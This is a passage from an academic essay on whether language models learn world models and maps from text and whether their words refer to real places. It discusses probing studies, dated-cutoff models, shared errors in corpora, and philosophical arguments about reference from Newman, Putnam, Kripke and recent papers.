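| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |

The first three rows show very little, because a model that recalls few earlier events can't be expected to recall later ones, even if they leaked into its training data. Talkie-1930 is the most informative, since it recalled a third of the earlier events and almost none of the later ones.

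Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their source. The model had some information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, both after its cutoff. Their filter dated each volume by the year its journal began, so it let through later volumes of journals that started before 1913. The model got the information from this misdated text rather than by predicting the events from earlier writing.

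So when the world changes and the text doesn't, the model still matches the text. An atlas printed in 1913 is out of date in the same way, but it still shows Europe and not just facts about printing. If a model contained only facts about text, TypewriterLM's picture of Europe could never go out of date, because it would remain an accurate summary of old books.

Dated models could test this much more finely. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project to train models on Polish text from before 1918, lists several other families of dated models. One, ChronoGPT, has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Probing such a series would show whether a model's map changes when a country splits or a city changes its name, and how long the change takes. The Polish models would also be a good test, since there was no independent Polish state for most of the period their texts cover.

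#### Where only the style changes

One of Luo and colleagues' side experiments supports the critic more than the historical recall does. They used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description, often of an everyday activity. They kept 5,362 examples on fairly timeless topics such as cooking, fishing and looking after animals. Then they had a modern model rewrite some of these in the style and setting of around 1800, so that someone baking cookies might be baking biscuits at the hearth, leaving 2,048 rewritten examples.

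Removing the modern topics barely changed the scores, but rewriting changed them a lot. The modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Physical facts, such as how dough behaves, are the same in both centuries. The rewriting changed some of the objects as well as the prose, so style may not account for the whole effect. Still, some of what the models have learned about daily life evidently depends on the wording people use to describe it.

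#### Where the place is invented

The same procedure recovers a layout from text whether the places are real or invented. Louwerse and Benesh found that word counts from Tolkien's novels predict the positions of cities in Middle-earth, and Park's model located the invented cities of Atlantis as accurately as any others when its corpus included them from the start.

Mitchell notes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that people also form models of imaginary worlds and reason with them. A reader who has never been to Novosibirsk learns from other text that it is real and Mordor is not. A large model can learn this too, since its corpus contains many statements that Tolkien made up Middle-earth. But neither the layout alone nor a probe can show which place is real.

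#### Shared mistakes

These cases have a common pattern, which a formula makes clearer. Suppose that n writers estimate a distance. Each makes an independent error of typical size σ, and they all share an additional error b, perhaps because they used the same faulty map. The average of their estimates then has a typical error of

√(b² + σ²/n)

With σ at 120 km and b at 30 km, one writer is typically off by 124 km and the average of a hundred by 32 km. More writers can bring the average's error closer to 30 km but never below it. A model that learns from many texts can therefore be closer to the truth than nearly all of them, as long as their mistakes are independent, but it has no protection against mistakes that everyone makes.

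Geographers have made this kind of mistake. For most of the nineteenth century, European maps of West Africa showed a long range called the Mountains of Kong, which mapmakers copied from one another until an expedition in the late 1880s found that it didn't exist. A model trained only on text from 1850 would presumably learn the same error.

The latitude that a probe reads for Paris depends, through the text, on where Paris is, so it is wrong to claim that the recovered facts about ordinary geography are only about text. The critic is right that a model has no other access to the world to correct the text with, and that where the whole corpus omits a fact or gives an outdated or mistaken one, we should expect the model to do the same.

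### Did people do the inferring?

The remaining claim is that people found out where everything is and the model merely copies them. The most obvious support for it comes from Farrell and colleagues, who argue that large models are a cultural technology rather than intelligent agents in the making. In their view, the models let people use information that others have gathered, as writing, print and internet search do. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up essay from 2026, likens them to libraries and languages, and also to markets and bureaucracies.

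The comparison with markets, however, suggests that models do more than copy. Farrell and colleagues cite the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that a price summarises far more about supply and demand than any buyer or seller knows. Such summaries, they write, "go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people". They also expect that large models could reveal patterns in text and images that no single person can see. On this view, a model may contain a layout that no contributor had thought of and still be a cultural technology rather than a mind.

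#### Who held the layout?

People already knew where the world's cities are. Surveyors had measured the positions, and atlases and databases had collected them, even if no one could recite all 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's list. By contrast, the reporters who wrote for the *Wall Street Journal* in the 1990s each knew their way around a few cities and were writing about subjects like bankruptcies or baseball. The map that Louwerse and Zwaan made from their articles came from thousands of decisions about which cities to mention together, none of them made to record geography.

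A model didn't necessarily copy a layout just because someone already knew it. The program that wrote Park's corpus had every city's coordinates, but it output only statements such as the distance between two cities, and the model had to reconstruct the positions. Whoever produced the Manhattan taxi routes had the full street map, but the model was trained only on lists of turns and had to infer the layout from them.

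The Indus Valley inscriptions that Recchia and Louwerse studied come closest to a corpus whose writers didn't know the layout of their region. The carvers knew whom they dealt with but probably had no picture of the whole area. However, archaeologists already knew where most of the sites were, and Recchia and Louwerse didn't use a language model.

Søgaard gives a general argument that language models don't just copy their training text. A model can memorise only a small fraction of that text, so it has to model the text more compactly to predict the rest. Llama-2 supports his argument, since even the largest version has about 29 training tokens for every parameter.

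This argument is sound for the corpus as a whole but weak for geography. The coordinates of every place in Gurnee and Tegmark's list would fit in a tiny fraction of the largest Llama-2's 70 billion parameters. A model could therefore memorise an entire gazetteer even if it couldn't memorise one page in a hundred of its corpus. Whether Llama-2 did so is unknown.

#### A collective world model

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, give the most developed account of how people could do the inferring together. They distinguish two kinds of world model, the private one that a person or animal builds through its own senses and actions, and an impersonal description of how things are. A language model seems unable to have the private kind and has no obvious way of getting the impersonal kind, since it has never encountered the world.

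They propose that language already contains a collective world model. People with different experiences have to agree on words to coordinate, and over generations this builds their combined knowledge into the language. In their account, society encodes experience into text and a language model decodes it. They call the text the "sole informational bottleneck" between people's minds and the model, and conclude that the resulting structure "is not learned from a vacuum; it is inherited."

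This fits the newspaper maps well. It also explains who held the layout, since a population can hold a collective model even if no member has all of it. It adds one link to the chain behind the data-processing inequality, which now runs from the world to people to text to weights.

But Taniguchi and colleagues go too far when they say that a model which predicts text well must develop a space that "necessarily mirrors" the structure of people's concepts. A bottleneck limits how much can get through, but doesn't guarantee that anything does. Yang and Park's models predicted their corpus about equally well, but not all of them developed good maps. In the taxi experiments, the models that had seen only shortest routes mostly failed to keep track of the intersections, although nearly every turn they predicted was legal.

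Some of the data in a corpus also never passes through anyone's mind. Weather stations publish readings automatically, and cameras attach coordinates to photographs that people post online. A model can learn from these without inheriting anyone's concepts.

If models inherit people's picture of the world, they should also inherit its distortions. Fulman and colleagues found that states and countries misled GPT-4 about directions much as they mislead people, which fits this prediction. However, any learner that stores places by region might make the same mistakes, even if it didn't inherit the regions from people. A better test would use a subject on which most people's mental map is wrong but the published measurements are right. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for their hypothesis is limited.

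Dated models could eventually test the claim about copying more directly. If a model with a strict cutoff contained a pattern that nobody noticed until decades later, it couldn't have copied it from anyone. Luo and colleagues mention a famous version of this idea, the Einstein test, a test of whether a model that has read only earlier physics could arrive at relativity. TypewriterLM, which correctly recalled 6% of the events that its own library covers, is far too weak for that. The leaked journals show how carefully researchers would have to check the dates.

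### Conditions that exclude trivial cases

Part of this dispute comes from using "world model" without defining it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition, with conditions designed to exclude uninteresting cases. The world produces data, the network turns the data into activations, and a simple function, such as a linear probe, extracts something from them. Under this definition, the network contains a world model if the result matches what you would get by simplifying the world directly. For Paris, the probe should give the same latitude as a surveyor.

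The function that reads the activations has to be simple. Otherwise, as with the nonlinear Othello probes, success might come from the probe or the data rather than the network. They add three conditions to this one.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use geography to show how easily a result can fail this condition. Compressed word counts already contain a rough linear model of geography, so a network that takes them as input may pass that model through. The three conclude that more work is needed to show that the world model Gurnee and Tegmark found is learned.

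Whether the objection is answered depends on what we treat as the input. When a language model processes "Paris", it receives only the name, with no table of counts. If the input is the prompt, much of the map is learned, because spelling accounts for only part of what the probes recover.

If we treat the corpus as the input, researchers can test the corpus version of the objection. Barenholtz's comparison comes close to such a test. Static word vectors gave him most of the coarse map without a language model, but Llama-2's activations also contained some order within countries that neither the country nor the word vectors could explain. That finer order meets the condition unless someone finds it in a better summary of the word counts.

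The comparison has to use compressed counts. A full row of Karkada and colleagues' table has 25,000 numbers, and a probe with 25,000 weights could fit the latitudes of a few thousand towns perfectly even if the counts had nothing to do with geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make the same point in a footnote, and it implies that the corpus version of the objection needs some limit on what counts as reading the answer from the corpus, because otherwise no model could pass.

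A world model is *emergent*, in their sense, if no simple function can read it from the network's output. This condition is meant to exclude networks whose task already requires them to produce the state in question. Read literally, it would exclude almost everything in a language model. Llama-2 computes scores for 32,000 possible tokens from at most 8,192 activations, mostly by weighted sums. Because there are more scores than activations, the activations can usually be recovered from the scores, so a probe on the scores could recover nearly anything that a probe on the last layer can. Judged by the condition's purpose, the map partly passes, because predicting the next word rarely requires a latitude, although it does whenever the text goes on to state one.

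Finally, a world model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the world model predicts. The evidence for this is good in the taxi model trained on random walks, where altering the record of the current intersection usually changed the next turn to match. It is much weaker for the positions of real cities, because the interventions on longitude and on Tokyo's position had only modest effects.

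Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a *local* world model, one that works for only some kinds of input. The land-or-water maps fit that description, since a model may give good answers about coastlines and poor ones about the streets of Los Angeles.

### What each side has to concede

Critics have to give up the objection about prompts for places and dates. They also have to give up the step from "the map is a function of the corpus" to "the model has no map", because it would apply equally to Le Verrier. The experiments with controlled corpora also count against them, since they show that networks can work out a layout that no training text states. The remaining, narrower question is how much of their geography large language models worked out and how much they copied from pages of coordinates.

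People who see a map in these models usually concede too little. A high R² for the whole world is weak evidence that a model has done anything remarkable, since word counts already contain most of the coarse layout. There is little evidence so far that models use the positions of real cities the way a traveller uses a map. A model can learn that its corpus is wrong only from more text or from people who correct it.

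Even a good map is a modest kind of world model. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. She places the geography in word vectors at the level of a map. A map can show which of two cities is further north, but not what would happen to Cairo if the Nile changed course. A map inside a language model is also useful only if the model's later layers can use it, which is why the lack of intervention experiments on real cities matters so much.

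## Does recovering a map let a model refer to the places on it?

Bender and Koller's octopus could make a map, though they don't discuss this. Suppose A often describes walks around the island, such as one from Shell Beach to Long Point before breakfast. Neighbouring places would appear in the same messages, and longer walks would take more time. After enough messages, the octopus could work out the island's layout, though perhaps as a mirror image. It still couldn't tell which real stretch of sand is Shell Beach, even if a storm washed it ashore there.

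A map learned from a corpus raises a question about reference that Othello-GPT's board tracking did not. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on random games that nobody had played on a physical board. An Othello position is the same whether the discs are wood or pixels, so once a model has recovered the position's structure, there is nothing else for it to identify. Paris, however, is a particular city, and a second place with the same layout would not be Paris, so recovering the layout may not be enough to refer to the city.

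### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts relate to one another, but not what the parts or the relations are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing, because any set with enough members can be arranged to have any given structure.

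Suppose a map has four points labelled Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille, and all we know is that some relation links each point to the next. In logic, a relation is just a list of pairs, so the pairs Lima–Oslo, Oslo–Cairo and Cairo–Perth form a relation with exactly the same structure. We can also copy the distances in France by assigning 200 to Lima–Oslo, 390 to Oslo–Cairo, and so on. If we claim only that something in the world has the structure of this map, we are claiming little more than that the world contains at least four things.

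The obvious reply is that the number assigned to Lima and Oslo isn't the distance between them, which is about 11,000 km. If we require real distances in kilometres, Lima and the others no longer fit. Even among the four French cities, only one of the 24 ways of assigning the names fits, because the six distances between them are all different.

### Putnam's permutation argument

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that this reply fails if we can specify the relation only with more words, because we can reinterpret those words too. Suppose "Lille" names Paris, "Paris" names Lyon, and "Lyon" names Lille. If "north of" keeps its usual meaning, "Lille is north of Lyon" now means that Paris is north of Lille, which is false. But we can also reinterpret "north of", so that it applies to two cities when the city ordinarily called by the first one's new name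 lies north of the city ordinarily called by the second one's new name. Paris has the new name "Lille" and Lille has the new name "Lyon". The cities ordinarily called by those names are Lille and Lyon, and Lille does lie north of Lyon, so the sentence is true again.

We can change what a language's names and predicates refer to, all together, so that every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false. Putnam used a version of this argument to interpret "cat" as referring to cherries. Adding the sentence "The word 'Lille' refers to Lille" doesn't rule out these reinterpretations, because we can reinterpret "refers" as well.

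If a reader can learn from a corpus only which sentences are true, a trillion words rule out the reinterpretation no better than a hundred do. The same is true of people's sentences, but most philosophers still think people can talk about Lille. They conclude that something besides the truth of sentences fixes what names refer to. They disagree about what that is, and so about whether language models have it.

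### Matching the map to something else

Søgaard replies to Newman that we can't choose the relation inside a language model, because closeness between its vectors means their cosine, and that the correspondences that matter involve relations people recognise, such as distance in space or time. Fixing the cosine answers only part of the objection, because Newman was free to choose any relation in the world. Limiting the choice to recognisable relations answers more of it. David Lewis gave Putnam a similar answer in 1984, arguing that some things and relations are more natural candidates for reference than others. If he was right, real distance is a better candidate than our invented numbers, even if nobody specifies it.

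Søgaard's evidence is that researchers have matched word vectors in two languages without a dictionary, using only the similar shapes of the two sets, and have matched text vectors to image vectors with very little help. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate to other words.

The octopus could do something similar with a sea chart that shows three beaches but not their names. Suppose A's messages imply that Shell Beach is 2 km from Long Point, Long Point is 3 km from Crab Cove, and Crab Cove is 4 km from Shell Beach. On the chart, the first beach is 3 km from the second and 2 km from the third, and the second and third are 4 km apart. Only Long Point is 2 km from one beach and 3 km from the other, so it must be the first beach. Crab Cove is then the second and Shell Beach the third.

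However, the chart is itself a representation, and it is about the island only because someone surveyed that island. An identical island elsewhere would fit both the chart and the messages. Søgaard allows for this by distinguishing weak reference, a link to another representation such as an image, from strong reference, a link to the world. He claims evidence only for weak reference.

A corpus helps with this kind of matching. A prompt that mentions three towns gives only a triangle, and the Earth has many similar triangles, while thousands of accurately placed names would fit only one arrangement of real places. But the maps researchers have recovered from language models are far from accurate. With the median error of 760 km that Barenholtz found for Llama-2, "Paris" could just as well be London, Brussels or Lyon. A model also associates Paris with the Seine and the Eiffel Tower, which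 would narrow down the possible cities, but its position on the map can't be what makes the name refer to Paris.

A linear probe isn't good evidence for Søgaard's view either, because its weights are fitted to true coordinates. A match that uses no known positions would be better evidence, but the one Chen and colleagues found was weak.

### Does the model use the match?

Williams agrees that structural correspondences are too easy to find to establish reference on their own. He argues that a correspondence can make an internal state about something only if the system exploits that correspondence, and he divides this requirement into two conditions.

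The first requirement is that later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states. Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which the neurons in a person's brain differ slightly in colour. The colours might happen to mirror something in the person's surroundings, but they represent nothing because nothing in the brain responds to them.

The second is that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's behaviour depends on those patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't explain why it catches flies. A rat's place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations, are a better candidate. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat finds a short route because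 the connections between these cells mirror which places are close together.

Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Williams describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in which a model got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector to its activations. Adding the same vector produced "Beijing" when the prompt was about China and "Mogadishu" when it was about Somalia, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model's later layers therefore respond to how country and capital vectors relate. But the study doesn't show that a model uses distances between places in the same way.

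The second condition depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. He argues that a model's training history determines its task. Pretraining, the first stage, rewards only predicting text. When developers then adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, they reward true answers partly because they are true.

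Williams proposes changing a model's activations in two ways to find out which correspondence it uses. One change would bring their layout closer to the real world, and the other closer to the statistics of text. If the model relies on the real layout, the first change should improve its performance more. The test needs cases where the world and the text differ, such as when two nearby towns are on opposite sides of a border and few writers mention them together. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues' experiment on city positions doesn't settle the matter, because they adjusted only the match with real positions. They also counted correct answers, although both of their models had been trained only to predict text.

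This shows why evidence from a prompt doesn't automatically carry over to a corpus. Millière and Buckner treat Othello-GPT as a clear example of a system that exploits a structural correspondence, but say it is controversial whether large language models do so with real-world structures. Othello transcripts contain only legal moves, so they can rarely conflict with the game they describe, whereas text about a border region can easily conflict with its geography.

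Using a structure may still not be enough to identify a particular place. If someone built an exact copy of Manhattan's streets in a desert, the taxi model's record of its current intersection would work equally well there.

### What did training select the state for?

The taxi model learned from routes in Manhattan, not in the desert, so its history could settle which city its states are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) combines this kind of history with information. It starts from a problem much like Newman's. Indefinitely many networks of representations could each be coherent, so something outside the network has to pick out the one that fits our world.

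A state carries information about something if the two are reliably connected, as smoke is with fire. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which smoke is not, so theories of this kind add a history of selection. Neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured them for carrying information about edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

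A direction in a model's activations that tracks latitude probably meets the information condition. It varies with the real latitudes of places because those latitudes affected what people wrote in the corpus. Othello-GPT's random games, by contrast, carried no information about any particular board.

According to Millière and Buckner, Stoljar and Zhang (2025) deny that this kind of link is enough for a model to think about the world. They argue that thinking requires rationality, and that a model could at best draw conclusions about bananas from the probability of the word "bananas", which is bad evidence. But word statistics are not always bad evidence. Louwerse and Zwaan got a rough map from them, although their reasoning depended on knowing that people write about neighbouring cities together, and it isn't clear that a model has an equivalent premise.

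The selection condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards only prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training on human ratings. But the maps appear before that stage. Gurnee and Tegmark found geography in Pythia, which was not trained on human ratings. On this account, Pythia's latitude direction may carry information about Paris without being about Paris. For a chatbot's latitude direction to meet the condition, the ratings would have to preserve or adjust it *because* it helps the chatbot give true answers about places.

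To show this, researchers would need to compare a model before and after the feedback and check what the direction contributes to the answers that people rate highly. They could also study the model's mistakes. Millière and Buckner describe a test that would work for geography. Suppose a model wrongly says that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon. If a probe finds that the model's latitude for Toronto is too high, and lowering it corrects the answer, the error probably came from a misrepresented latitude. This test assumes we already have reason to think the state the probe reads is supposed to track latitude.

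Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, so giving the octopus a camera would not be enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have much richer information than a language model, and could presumably predict what A would see on arriving at Shell Beach. But it would still only be predicting recordings that other people had made. Their conclusion is hard to accept for the octopus, because it seems to lack the ability to recognise the beach, but on their view recognising a place and referring to it are different abilities.

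Søgaard objects that an account of reference based on human feedback leads to absurd results. Suppose the feedback stage happens to change nothing, so the finished chatbot has the same weights as the original model. The chatbot's words would refer and the original's would not, and the same would be true of downloaded copies of each. This may be less absurd than he thinks, because history often matters in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, isn't money. But if reference depends on history, we could not determine from probes or interventions alone whether a model's map is about the Earth.

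### Names with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something even if the speaker knows almost nothing about it. They imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence claiming that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. His use of the name refers to Peano because it traces back to him through other people's use of it. If ants happened to leave the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

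This view, which comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Putnam, also explains how a name can refer to one of several identical places. "Shell Beach" refers to the beach on A's island, however many identical islands there are, because A's use of the name began there. The view avoids the permutation argument for the same reason, since what "Lille" refers to depends on how people came to use the name, not on which sentences containing it are true.

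So the octopus may be able to refer to Shell Beach without being able to find it. This doesn't contradict Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could *learn* the relation between words and things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words *have* that relation. They end by imagining a man, Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and communicates only through a screen. They think most people would accept that he could refer to Peano if he learned to write competently.

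On this account, the map plays no part in fixing what the model refers to. A model that put Paris in the Pacific would still refer to Paris, just as Luke refers to Peano. The account also gives a clear answer in a case that is difficult for structural accounts. GPT-3.5 took Treutlein and colleagues' label for Ankara to mean Istanbul. The label referred to Ankara all along because the researchers had given it to Ankara, so the model was mistaken. If the model's internal match fixed the reference, the label would seem to refer to Istanbul, and the answer would have been correct.

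The main objection is that hearing a name isn't enough to refer with it. Kripke held that a speaker must also intend to use the name for whatever the people they got it from used it for. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises this objection against Mandelkern and Linzen, who had already replied that young children refer successfully without thinking about their language community, so the intention can be very slight. They leave open whether a language model could have even a slight intention of this kind.

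Millière and Buckner survey ways around the requirement that philosophers have since suggested. Koch (2025) argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp (2025) drops the requirement, because people sometimes pass on names involuntarily or by mechanical repetition. Both replies seem better suited to ordinary names such as "Paris" than to names a model makes up.

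Søgaard worries instead that the account is too generous. A model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same causal connection to its corpus as a good model. Others object that models process fragments of words, so "Novosibirsk" may reach them as several pieces, none of which has a history as a name. This objection is weak, because a typesetter also assembles names from letters that have no such history, and the printed names still refer.

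*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives structure a larger role. On its account, if a model's words refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left patterns in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. The maps from word counts are an example. Reporters used the names Memphis and Nashville to refer to the real cities, and this left an association between the names in the text. The history of use still determines which city a name refers to, and the map is one of the things that history produced.

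### Borrowed names and new ones

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the idea, also held by Farrell and colleagues, that language models are cultural technologies. They distinguish a person's act of referring from the reference of the words on a page. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in a basic way. In the thousandth printed copy, it refers to him derivatively, because the copy comes from the original. The word would still refer derivatively if a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier that happened to copy it.

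Unlike a library, which only repeats its books, a language model writes new sentences. To show how a new sentence could still get its meaning from existing text, Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with others from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. They argue that if a program that picked words at random happened to produce the same sentence, the individual words would refer but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

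The name-swapping program can therefore write about Memphis and Nashville without any information about where they are. On the library account, a map can make a model's sentences about places more accurate, but the sentences would be about those places even without the map. The relevant evidence is whether the model's output depends in the right way on its training text, so that a model trained on nonsense would produce nonsense, rather than what happens when researchers intervene on latitude.

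New names are harder to explain in this way. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models seem able to invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture made of typed characters, and then use the name to refer to it. No earlier text used that name for that thing, so the model cannot have borrowed the reference from one. They argue that the simplest explanation is that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. Some philosophers think that a system has such states whenever attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On that view, these cases are evidence that language models have them. Pepp suggests a less demanding explanation, that the model has a basic capacity to have a particular object in mind.

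A map could help a model refer to a place with a new name. Suppose a user asks a model to invent a town halfway between Lille and Lyon, and it calls the town Valbrune. At first the description is enough, since it uses two existing names to pick out a spot near Troyes. But later the user might ask how far Valbrune is from Dijon, or what its winters are like. If the model's answers all fit the same spot, and changing one position represented in its activations shifts them all together, then the map learned from the corpus would be helping to determine which place a name introduced in the conversation stands for. Park's small model failed to do this with the cities of Atlantis when its fine-tuning gave only distances.
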